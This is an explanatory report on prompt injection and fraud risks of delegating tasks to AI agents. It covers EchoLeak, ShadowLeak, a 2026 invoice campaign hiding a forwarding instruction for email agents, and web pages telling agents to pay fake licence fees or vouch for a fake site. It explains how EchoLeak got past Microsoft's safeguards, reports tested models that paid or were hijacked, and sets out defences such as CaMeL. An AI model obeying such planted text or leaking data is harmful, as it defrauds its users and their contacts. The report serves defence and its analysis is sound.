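# Security and fraud risks of delegating tasks to AI agents

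## How an AI agent acts for someone, and how an attacker can reach it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. Chatbots in 2023 mostly answered questions, whereas agents in 2026 file expenses, write and run code, reply to suppliers and buy things. People and firms delegate this work to save time, and they save little if the agent has to ask for approval before every step. But an agent working alone also reads a lot of text written by strangers, and its language model may treat that text as instructions. Criminals can also pose as somebody's agent, or run their own agents to send spam and commit fraud.

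The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the AI company Anthropic (2026) noted in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, but developers give similar descriptions of how agents work. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four parts: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails the model operates under; the tools, such as mail, a calendar or expense software; and the environment, which determines which files and systems the agent can reach. The agent plans a step, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes or needs an answer from a human.

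### Sorting a mailbox

The owner of a small building firm might tell her agent to sort the morning's email into folders and forward any supplier invoices to her bookkeeper.

Before the model produces anything, the software around it assembles one long text containing the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool (search the mailbox, open a message, move it, send one) and the owner's request. The model's first output is a tool call, which consists of a function's name and its arguments. In this case, the call requests all unread messages. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so ordinary software reads the call, fetches the messages and adds them to the end of the same text. Say there are nine messages, including a newsletter, some notes from colleagues and an invoice for timber.

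The model continues from this longer text. It produces one call that moves the newsletter and another that forwards the timber invoice to the bookkeeper. Depending on the settings, the software carries out each call immediately or waits for the owner's approval. Each call returns a confirmation, also as text. At the end, the model writes the owner a short note, which may be all she reads, stating that nine messages were filed and one invoice was forwarded.

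Because the software fetches the owner's email, anyone who knows the owner's address can write part of the text from which the model produces its next step. A sender could add a line to an invoice asking for a copy of another message to be sent to an outside address. If the model produces the matching tool call, the software will run it as it ran the others.

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attack found while testing Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent. A model that OpenAI had trained to search for attacks planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI used attacks found this way to retrain the agent. The company says attacks can also arrive through attachments,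 calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and ordinary web pages.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The planted email is an example of prompt injection, text written to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The idea predates today's agents. In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do something else. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types a command into a field on a website and the site's database runs it. The phrase had already appeared on Twitter in May 2022, the same month that Jonathan Cefalu of the firm Preamble reported the flaw to OpenAI.

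These early attacks were direct, meaning that the attacker typed the text into the system himself. Within days, Twitter users were attacking a recruitment startup's bot this way for fun. The bot was supposed to reply cheerfully to posts about remote work, but they got it to reveal its instructions and post a threat against the president. This embarrassed the startup but did little harm to anyone else.

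In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, in which an outside attacker places instructions in material the agent reads during its work, such as an email, web page or file. The attacker needs no access to the system, and the user becomes the victim. The team showed that text invisible to a person viewing a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. They also described what might follow once models could act: mail assistants that hand over private data, search assistants that recommend scam sites as trustworthy, and messages that spread between mailboxes because the assistant reading them can also send email. A successful injection of this kind results in agent hijacking, in which the agent uses its permissions for the attacker.

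### Instructions and data in one stream

Programmers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately so that the database never runs the entry. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their existing architecture.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is hard to separate instructions from data in a language model. A database engine handles commands and stored values separately, whereas a language model uses all its input to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Training can make the model favour the developer's words over a web page's, but the underlying technology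 has no built-in distinction between them.

Developers label which text came from the developer, the user or a tool, and train the model to rank these sources. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied what happens to those labels inside the model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to identify the label on passages that were otherwise identical, so it could learn only from the effect of the label. Yet when they gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labeled as a tool's output, the probe mostly classified it as user text. The more strongly it did so, the more likely an attack on an agent was to work, with success rates ranging from 2% at the low end to 70% at the high end. On this evidence, style can outweigh the labels, so an attacker can make a model treat text as the user's by writing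 it the way a user would.

One response is to change the model's architecture. An ordinary model turns a word into the same list of numbers whether the word appears in an instruction or in data, such as a document. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes two versions of that list, one for instructions and one for data, so that the two differ from the start. Models built this way separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training.

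Better separation would help, but it would not settle every case. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes a document with a line asking the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. That line is content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has told the agent to do what the document requires. Checking the sender's identity does not settle every case either. A request for confidential figures may be honest from a colleague and an attack from a stranger, but a dishonest colleague gets past any filter that trusts internal mail. The same difficulty arises if the builder lets the agent pay her invoices, because the agent has to take the amount and the account number from a stranger's text.

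Models have nonetheless become much harder to hijack. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attack texts had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025, and that attacks carried over from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger automated attacker, which still got through. They had switched off Gemini's protections outside the model, and they asked only for irrelevant tool calls, most of them harmless. The result therefore concerns the model's ability to tell whose instructions to follow, and doesn't show how likely a theft from a finished product is. OpenAI, which compares prompt injection to scams against people, doubts that it will ever be fully solved.

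### Why permissions decide the size of the harm

Permissions are what the agent is technically able to read, change, send or spend on its user's behalf. If the timber invoice is a fake containing an instruction to pay a new account, the harm it can do depends on the agent's permissions. A chatbot that can only summarise will at worst give the owner a wrong summary, which she may notice. An agent that can send mail may pass the false details to the bookkeeper under the owner's name. An agent with a payment account may send the money. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test environment, includes this last case in its simulated bank, where the user asks the agent to pay a bill and the attacker wants as much money as possible moved to his own account.

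David C therefore advises designers to ask what would happen if the attacker could use the agent's tools directly. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, borrowing an old term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into acting for them. He also cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level.

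If followed strictly, the rule would stop the builder's agent from doing its job, because an agent that reads strangers' mail could no longer forward anything. It might be enough to let the agent forward messages only to the bookkeeper's address. The bookkeeper could still receive a false invoice, but the agent couldn't forward mail to an attacker's address. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends a similar approach, comparing the agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps the refunds he can give because it expects some customers to lie to him.

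The other common safeguard is to ask the user before the agent acts. Anthropic lets users choose whether each action runs freely, needs approval or is blocked. It also concedes that people start to stop paying attention to repeated requests, and that if every action needs approval, the person might as well do the task themselves.

An agent can cause harm within its permissions without an attacker being involved. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a certain person, meaning only the emails that fit both descriptions. The agent deletes every email that fits either one. From the outside, the damage may look much like the result of an attack.

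### Three kinds of risk

The risk described so far is hijacking, in which an attacker deceives the agent. No person has to believe anything false for the attack to work, although the user may afterwards trust a closing note that leaves out what happened. The first loss falls on the user or the user's employer, whose mail, files or money the agent could reach, but other people may also be harmed. In tests described in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planted an instruction for an agent to email everyone its user was due to meet, addressing each by name and including a link that an attacker could control. The recipients would have had good reason to trust the sender.

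Impersonation deceives a shop, bank or website about who is acting and with whose authority. A criminal's software may claim to be a customer's agent, perhaps for a customer who has never used one, or an agent may pass for a person on a site that expects people. When a shop ships goods for an order the supposed customer never placed, the loss falls first on the account holder if the payment stands, or on the shop if it doesn't. Contracts and card rules then decide who bears the loss in the end.

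When criminals use their own agents to send spam or commit fraud in bulk, the agents do what their operators want, and nobody has tampered with them. The deception is aimed at the people who receive the messages. Recipients who believe the messages lose money, and even those who are never fooled lose working hours reading and rejecting them.

A single incident can combine all of these. For example, a hijacked agent can email fraudulent messages to its user's contacts under the user's name.

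### What scale changes

An attacker who plants text on a web page reaches every agent that reads it with no extra effort, whereas a con artist has to work on one victim at a time. If ten thousand agents each read the page once and the text worked on one in a hundred, the attacker could expect about a hundred successes.

Successful attacks may come in clusters, because many agents run on the same few models and an attacker's text may work on a great many of them at once, or on none. Some attacks also work on more than one model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes families of attacks that carried over between models and between kinds of task. In that competition, at least one attack succeeded against each of the 13 models.

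Repeating an attack also improves the chance of success, because a model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not so independent. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each against an agent running on a 2024 Claude model, average success rose from 57% to 80%, while independent attempts at 57% would have come very close to 100%. Some of the five tasks probably stayed hard however often the testers tried.

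In March 2026, Anthropic still thought that most attackers could earn more from phishing or ransomware than from attacking agents. It expected that to change as agents gained access to more valuable things. Attackers can also combine phishing with attacks on agents. In October, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

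## The invoice fraud campaign of October 2026 that addressed email agents

On 22 October 2026, the email security firm Sublime Security observed a batch of false invoices that contained one message for people and another for AI agents. It published an account four days later, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) explains that the part people could see was ordinary invoice fraud. The emails typically went to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts, and carried invoices for about $88,000 from a supposed North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the controller's company. A fabricated chain of replies made it look as if the purchase was already under discussion, and a 10% discount that would soon expire gave the controller a reason to hurry.

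The emails also contained a line written in characters that mail programs don't display but that a language model may still receive. The line was an instruction for any agent reading the mailbox to forward the email, with its PDF unchanged, to an address at the recipient's company. The address was worded to suggest accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, and included a variation on the controller's username, so the attacker had apparently researched the companies beforehand.

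### Why forwarding an email helps the fraud

The invoice could move forward if either the controller or the agent fell for it. Adding the hidden line took almost no extra effort, since the attacker was already sending the email. The controller couldn't see the line, so it couldn't make her suspicious. In a company without an email agent, the fraud worked as it would have without the line.

The instruction did not ask the agent to pay anyone or steal anything, but a forwarded email can blur the separation many companies keep between approving an invoice and paying it. Accounts payable is likely to question an invoice from a stranger, but if the same invoice comes from the controller's mailbox, it looks as though she has read it and passed it on. Trent adds that the forwarded message may enter a payment queue, start an automated intake process, or reach someone who handles such invoices all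 day.

A cautious company might well let its agent forward mail to a colleague. A rule that lets the builder's agent forward mail only to her bookkeeper would not stop this attack, nor would a rule that limits a larger company's agent to internal addresses.

The attack could succeed only if the controller had an agent with permission to forward mail, the hidden characters reached the model intact, and the company had a mailbox under the name the attacker chose. Without that mailbox, the forwarded message would probably have bounced.

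Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary of the email, and some recognised an injection and recommended reporting it. Trent attributes the variation to how agents process invisible characters and how strictly they separate content from instructions. A model that left the text out of its summary may have ignored it, or may never have received it, because some software strips invisible characters first. The summary also can't show what that model would have done with a forwarding tool. Trent reports no test in which a model forwarded the email.

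No loss from the campaign has become public. Sublime's filter caught the messages it scanned, partly because of familiar signs such as a first-time sender asking for money and a fabricated thread. The hidden instruction and invisible characters made the email easier to catch for any filter that inspects the raw message. Sublime's records would not include copies sent to companies that use other filters. If one of those companies had paid, its investigators would have found a common type of false invoice, forwarded from a colleague's account. They could easily have blamed the colleague unless they checked the agent's logs. Whether the colleague or the agent forwarded the invoice might also affect which insurance policy pays.

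### EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's assistant

In June 2025, Aim Security published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a much more elaborate attack than the invoice campaign. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails, other messages and files to answer questions.

The attack began with an email that the employee didn't have to open. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of an email that refers to staff onboarding or leave of absence. When the employee later asked Copilot about either subject, Copilot found the attacker's email and read it together with the company's own material. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put sensitive details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software then tried to load the image, which sent the details to the attacker.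 Accounts of EchoLeak call it "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click a link or attachment, but the attack worked only if the employee asked a question that led Copilot to the attacker's email.

Microsoft had safeguards against each stage of the attack, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how it got past them. A prompt-injection classifier missed the email because it read like a request to a human colleague. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise the form of link the attacker used. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that could itself fetch an outside address. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave the employee no sign that anything had gone wrong.

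Copilot could not send email on its own, but the software that displayed its answers provided a way to pass information to an outsider. Somebody reviewing only Copilot's tools might have missed this. An agent's effective permissions include whatever other programs do automatically with its output.

Aim Security had a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft began partial repairs in the spring and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers. It also gives two official severity scores on a ten-point scale, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. These scores rate how easily an attacker could exploit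 a flaw and how much damage would follow, not how often attackers have exploited it.

The only people known to have carried out the EchoLeak attack are the researchers who reported it, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known time prompt injection was "weaponized" to take data from an AI system in commercial use. The idea wasn't new. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In those attacks the data left when somebody clicked a link, a step EchoLeak removed.

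A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email could make the agent look for sensitive messages, put their contents in a web address, and send them to the attacker by visiting it. The agent visited the address from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. It also has no publicly known victims.

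Willison attributes such thefts to what he calls the "lethal trifecta", in which a system can access private data, reads malicious text, and can send data out. Preventing the system from sending data out is often the most practical remedy, because an assistant that can't read private mail or messages from strangers isn't much use. That remedy would not have helped against the October campaign, because the attacker wanted the email to stay inside the company.

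### How often attackers try this

In May 2026, five months before the campaign, Bertiger and Wescott, a machine learning researcher and a detection specialist at Sublime, wrote that injection against agents that manage mailboxes was mostly "proof of concept". They expected to see little of it in practice until such agents became the norm. The attacks that made headlines, in which text gets a model to do something it shouldn't, made up less than 1% of what they saw.

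The following month, *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) said that "almost all" of the injections Sublime was encountering in the wild were attempts to make AI security tools pass a malicious email as harmless.

Some of these would not count as prompt injection under the definition used so far. Bertiger and Wescott describe a fake cloud storage notice with hidden text copied from an Adidas newsletter, and a fake health insurance message with a hidden passage from a romance novel. Neither passage contains instructions for a model. The sender hoped that a filter would weigh the harmless text against the suspicious parts and let the email through, much as earlier spammers padded their messages with innocent words. Excluding such cases would lower the total number of injections and raise the share aimed at agents, even though the number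 of attacks on agents would be unchanged.

Other emails fit the definition better. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden text that told a language model to classify the email as benign. Scholten and Filar found a phishing email with a passage that imitated data from the user's browser, then switched to the first person, as if an AI were describing its own policy. They think the attacker wanted the filter to mistake the passage for its own reasoning. The role confusion that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured may explain why an attacker would try this.

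It is unclear whether these tactics work. Sublime caught the examples it published. Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen "a few dozen" unique cases of the hidden-text tactic in one week, but had not seen it succeed.

For comparison, Microsoft (2026) described a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts payable departments to transfer nearly $50,000. The emails included a forged email thread and an invoice supposedly from the software company ServiceNow. The lure was almost the same as in October, but it was sent directly to the people who pay invoices. Criminals can evidently run invoice fraud on a very large scale by deceiving only people.

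Counting hidden characters would not reliably measure attacks on agents either. In a separate post, Microsoft (2026) reported a high-volume phishing campaign that used the same type of invisible character for a purpose other than instructing an AI.

There is even less public evidence of victims. In May 2026, the security firm Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler l'IA d'entreprise* (2026) that prompt injection had so far had only a handful of documented victims. The true number could be higher, because the user sees no sign of an attack like EchoLeak, and one like ShadowLeak may leave the employer no record. But companies that sell protection against these attacks have a strong incentive to publicise any victims they find, and in the spring both Sublime and Darktrace said there was little to report.

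The October campaign shows that at least one criminal group thought enough controllers had email agents to make a hidden line worth adding. Other groups may have thought the same, since Mascellino had reported a similar finding by Barracuda two weeks earlier. Neither case shows that the tactic makes money.

### Separating the reader from the tools

Email filters and models trained to resist injection have to recognise an attack, or at least not follow its instructions. Another defence is to give the model that reads the email no access to anything it could misuse, on the assumption that it will sometimes be fooled.

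In an invoice system built this way, the model that reads the email has no tools and can only fill in three fields: vendor, amount and due date. A separate component, which can be an ordinary program, has permission to schedule payments but receives only those fields, not the email. It looks up the vendor in the company's records, compares the amount with an existing order, and schedules a payment to the bank account already on file.

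If the October email entered this system, the reader might follow the hidden line, but it couldn't forward anything, and the form has no field for passing on the request. The attacker could influence only the three values. This protection depends on narrow fields. The amount must be a number, the date must be a date, and the vendor must match a name on the company's list. If the form also had a comments box and the second component were a language model, an instruction could reach that component through the box.

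Reddy and Gujral recommend a looser version for assistants like Copilot. They would mark text from outside the company with tags and tell the model never to follow commands between them. This is easier to add to an existing product, but it works only if the model follows that instruction. They also propose never placing external email in the same text as internal documents. That would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also rule out some useful answers, because an employee who asks what a supplier said about a project may need both.

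### CaMeL and its cost

Willison proposed a general form of this separation in 2023, in which one language model has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second reads the text but has no tools. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed the idea into a system called CaMeL.

A controller might ask CaMeL to forward the week's invoices to Maria in accounts payable. The first model receives only this request and writes a short program that fetches the week's emails, uses the second model to identify the invoices, and forwards those to Maria. Because the program is complete before the system opens any email, text in an email can't add a step to it.

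Even when the steps are fixed, an attacker may be able to change the data they use. If the controller asks the agent to send a report to whichever address a client gave in his last message, an attacker who can alter that message could redirect the report without changing the program. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against security rules. A rule might block sending confidential reports to an address taken from an outside email unless the user approves.

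The team tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the test environment that includes the simulated bank. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with what the paper calls provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%, so CaMeL completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks. "Provable" here means that the protection doesn't depend on a model noticing the attack, though it does depend on somebody writing the right rules.

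The design works poorly for tasks whose steps become clear only during the work. If the controller says "do what the auditor asks in her email", the first model can't write the program because it isn't allowed to read the email. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent, which makes each task more expensive. Strict rules produce more approval requests, which users tend to stop reading.

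Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking pose a harder problem, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design so that a model writes the whole plan in advance, with branches for what the agent might encounter. On OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks, the adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, a much larger loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo. The paper also describes a remaining attack, branch steering, in which the attacker can't add a step to the plan but can change what appears on the screen so that the agent takes the wrong approved branch.

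### False invoices with valid fields

The same limitation applies to the simple invoice system. A fraudster can leave out the hidden instruction and send a false invoice with a real vendor's name and a plausible amount and due date. The reader extracts all three correctly and hasn't been hijacked, so separating it from the payment tools doesn't prevent the fraud. The million emails that Microsoft described relied on this kind of plausibility.

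The checks that follow then determine whether the company pays. If it has never bought anything from the cybersecurity firm named on the October invoice, the invoice fails the vendor check. If the firm is a real supplier, the lack of a matching purchase order may expose the fraud. Even if the invoice passes both checks, the money goes to the real supplier as long as the system uses the bank account on file rather than the one on the invoice.

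The fraudster's best option is then to get the account on file changed, or to pose as a new supplier with no account on file. Trent advises companies to keep payment release, changes to supplier records and new bank details under human control, and to verify them with a call. These are standard precautions against invoice fraud and have little to do with AI. They also take up some of the time the company hoped to save by using an agent.

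Hidden text can also corrupt the fields, for example by getting the reader to report a different amount from the one a person would see. Checking the fields against an order catches this if an order exists, but changes to a free-form summary are harder to catch. ReversingLabs describes a laboratory test by the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email changed an AI summariser's output without any visible sign of tampering. The test used a single summariser with no protections, so it doesn't show how commercial products would perform. The CaMeL paper says its system can't prevent such attacks, because a misleading summary needs no forbidden tool call. A controller who approves payments based on summaries would have to open the invoices to notice the difference.

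## Websites with hidden instructions to make agents pay

An attacker who hides instructions on a website can wait for agents to come across them, whereas the attacker behind the October invoices had to choose companies and find somebody to write to at each one. In July 2026, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two such campaigns that ThreatLabz, the security firm's research team, had found on the open web. One tried to make agents pay for a worthless software licence, and the other tried to make them vouch for a fake website.

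### A three-dollar licence

The first campaign used a website that looked like documentation for a Python library (a package of ready-made code), but the library was fake. The attacker filled the page with terms that developers search for when an installation fails, so that it would rank highly in search results. An agent trying to fix a failed installation might then open the page.

Hidden text on the page attributed the error to a missing $3 licence key. The agent could pay by card through Stripe, a legitimate payment company, or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page displayed a fake key, so an agent might well have reported that it had solved the problem.

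The attacker hid one copy of the instructions beyond the edge of the visible page and another in the structured data that websites provide for search engines, such as a product's name and price. Zscaler thinks some agents may give this data more weight than ordinary text. Developers sometimes have to buy a licence when they install software, so an agent was probably more likely to follow a request to pay for one than an unrelated request, such as one to email company secrets.

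People who opened the page saw the same payment options, so the site could also defraud developers who weren't using an agent. Zscaler traced ten code repositories, each linked to a similar website, to the same attacker. They offered tools for things like restaurant bookings, visa applications and sneaker releases.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the low price may be deliberate. A payment of one to five dollars is unlikely to trigger a fraud alert and fits within a typical agent's spending limit. But the attacker would need more than 29,000 such payments to match one of the $88,000 invoices from October.

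### A fake site for tracking cryptocurrency

The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a web address resembling the real one. Hidden text instructed language models to treat this site as DeBank's official one and rank it first for questions such as how to log in or whether DeBank is safe. The models were also told not to mention the word in the address that might have revealed that the site was fake.

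An agent that followed these instructions would give its user a bad recommendation rather than make a payment, and the user might then enter login details on the fake site. A spending limit on the agent would not prevent this, because the mistake would be the user's.

### What Zscaler saw and what it tested

Zscaler found the websites but did not observe any user's agent paying. To test whether an agent would pay, the team built one with a browser and a payment tool, gave it no spending limit, and ran it with 26 language models in a closed environment where no real money could move. Four models made the payment: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, both from 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025.

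Four out of 26 is about 15%, but that doesn't mean 15% of agents in use would pay. The test gave each model equal weight, regardless of how many people use the model, and most commercial agents have a spending limit or approval step. The figure could also be too low, because Zscaler reports one result per model, and a model that declined to pay in the test might pay on another run.

For the DeBank site, the team removed the payment tool and asked the agent which addresses it could trust. None of the models accepted the fake site when they could compare it with the real one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other sources but not the real site, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had only the fake. An agent's maker could therefore prevent some of these mistakes by giving the agent the official addresses of banks and similar services.

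Zscaler did not confirm any payment by a victim of either campaign, although an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) mentions financial losses. The attacker's wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, so the payments may have come from earlier frauds. Some victims could have paid by card, and those payments would not appear in a public record as cryptocurrency payments do. Zscaler's tests show that a real page could make four models pay when they ran in an agent that Zscaler had built without a spending limit, which is not enough to support its claim of "measurable real-world impact".

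### How common such pages are

Other firms had already found websites asking agents for money. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, lists twelve cases from the web. In four of them, the hidden text is meant to make the agent pay for a subscription, make a donation, buy a $45 pair of running shoes, or transfer $5,000 through PayPal. Some of these may be pushy marketing rather than theft. The donation request, for instance, was on a site that offers 3D models. The other eight include instructions to delete a database, print the word "cabbage" five million times, and give a spa good reviews.

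The running-shoe site also appears on Zscaler's list, so the two firms had found parts of the same operation. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by the security firm Forcepoint, describes ten live cases, and one of the sites behind the $5,000 request is among them. Adding the three lists together would therefore count some attackers twice.

Unit 42 also describes a case it first reported in December 2025, in which a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI advertisement reviewer approve it. The victims would be people who saw the advertisement and bought the glasses. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a working advertisement reviewer.

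Of all the injections Unit 42 detected, 28.6% were aimed at producing irrelevant output, 14.2% at destroying data, and 6.2% at making unauthorised transactions. Unit 42 doesn't give the total, so the 6.2% could represent a handful of pages or thousands.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion pages each month. The team looked for well-known prompt injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection. The number of injections Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

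Google doesn't give the starting number behind the 32% increase, which could be a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of what it found was unsophisticated, including pranks, attempts to promote a business and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. The archive it searched leaves out most social media, and a search for well-known phrases may also miss a page that explains in ordinary language why the agent needs a $3 licence.

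For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the archive's October 2025 snapshot. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) they searched, and the sites' own operators had written about four-fifths of the injections. Many were meant to disrupt AI systems or stop them from copying content. None of the team's categories concerns payments.

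The team also tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarise web pages. Small models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, perhaps because the models could tell that the instructions came from a comment or another hidden part of the page. This is some evidence against Zscaler's idea that putting instructions in structured data makes them more persuasive, though neither team tested it directly.

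Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) counts malicious prompts detected in the AI traffic that the security firm monitors. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of what the firm observed in May, while the rate for short ones stayed about the same. Check Point considers this consistent with a rise in indirect prompt injection, because web pages and documents tend to be long.

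But a text's length doesn't show where it came from, since users can paste in long documents too. Check Point points out that agents have also been feeding more long texts to models, which could explain part of the increase. Check Point's promotional page *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* nonetheless says in its headline that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months, a stronger claim than the data support. None of the counts by Google, Unit 42 or Check Point includes how many agents followed an instruction or how much money they sent.

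### Why browser agents are exposed

A browser normally keeps websites apart under a rule called the same-origin policy. If someone has her email open in one tab and a stranger's blog in another, the blog's code can't read her email. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, points out that browser agents remove this separation because their job is to carry information between sites. An agent can read the blog, switch to the email tab, and do anything there that its user could.

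A hijacked agent usually doesn't have to log in. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks* (2026) warns that Anthropic's browser extension stays logged in, so it has continuing access to accounts such as Google Drive and Slack. Those services receive requests from the user's browser and account, so the agent's actions look much like the user's.

The security firm Zenity (2026) demonstrated a group of attacks called PleaseFix on Perplexity's Comet browser in March. In one, the attacker sent a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, the agent also opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. Hackread's *PleaseFix Flaw Lets Hackers Access 1Password Vault via Comet AI Browser* describes a second attack, on users who had connected Comet to the password manager 1Password. If the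 vault was unlocked, the agent could look up passwords in it or change the master password.

Zenity Labs says it reported the file attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. Perplexity rated it critical and changed Comet's code so that the agent could no longer open local files. On 13 February 2026, Zenity confirmed that the fix worked. The fix is dependable because it blocks access even if the model is fooled. But Perplexity couldn't protect web pages and email in the same way, because a browser agent needs them more than it needs local files.

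Zenity co-founder Michael Bargury said in the company's Business Wire announcement that PleaseFix is a vulnerability inherent in agents, "not a bug". In August, Zenity extended the demonstrations to other products at the Black Hat security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT Atlas and Microsoft's Edge alongside Comet. Notebookcheck reports that the attack on Claude required one prepared email and an ordinary request to summarise the inbox. The agent then leaked the user's Gmail, shared the user's entire Google Drive with the attacker, and let the attacker take over accounts including Slack. According to Callahan, some vendors declined to make changes.

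### Attacks on browsers and memory in July 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) groups four pieces of research that appeared within about ten days in July, on forged clicks in Claude for Chrome, poisoned memory, a cheap backdoor, and connectors (links between an agent and outside services) that can change. The first two are closest to the problem of an agent acting in its user's name.

Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has nine built-in tasks that a user can start with a click. Some of them read Gmail, Google Docs or Google Calendar. Manifold Security found that the extension didn't check whether a person had made the click, so another extension the user had installed could fake it if that extension could run code on Claude's website. The fake click starts a built-in task that the user never requested, so the attacker doesn't need to plant misleading text for the model.

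The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May, after researchers found a related flaw, Anthropic limited such outside requests to a fixed set of tasks but did not restrict which extensions could send them. TechRadar reports that Manifold told Anthropic about the forged clicks on 21 May and that the company acknowledged the report the next day. The flaw was still present in the version released on 7 July. According to OffSeq, Anthropic was tracking it as part of a broader issue.

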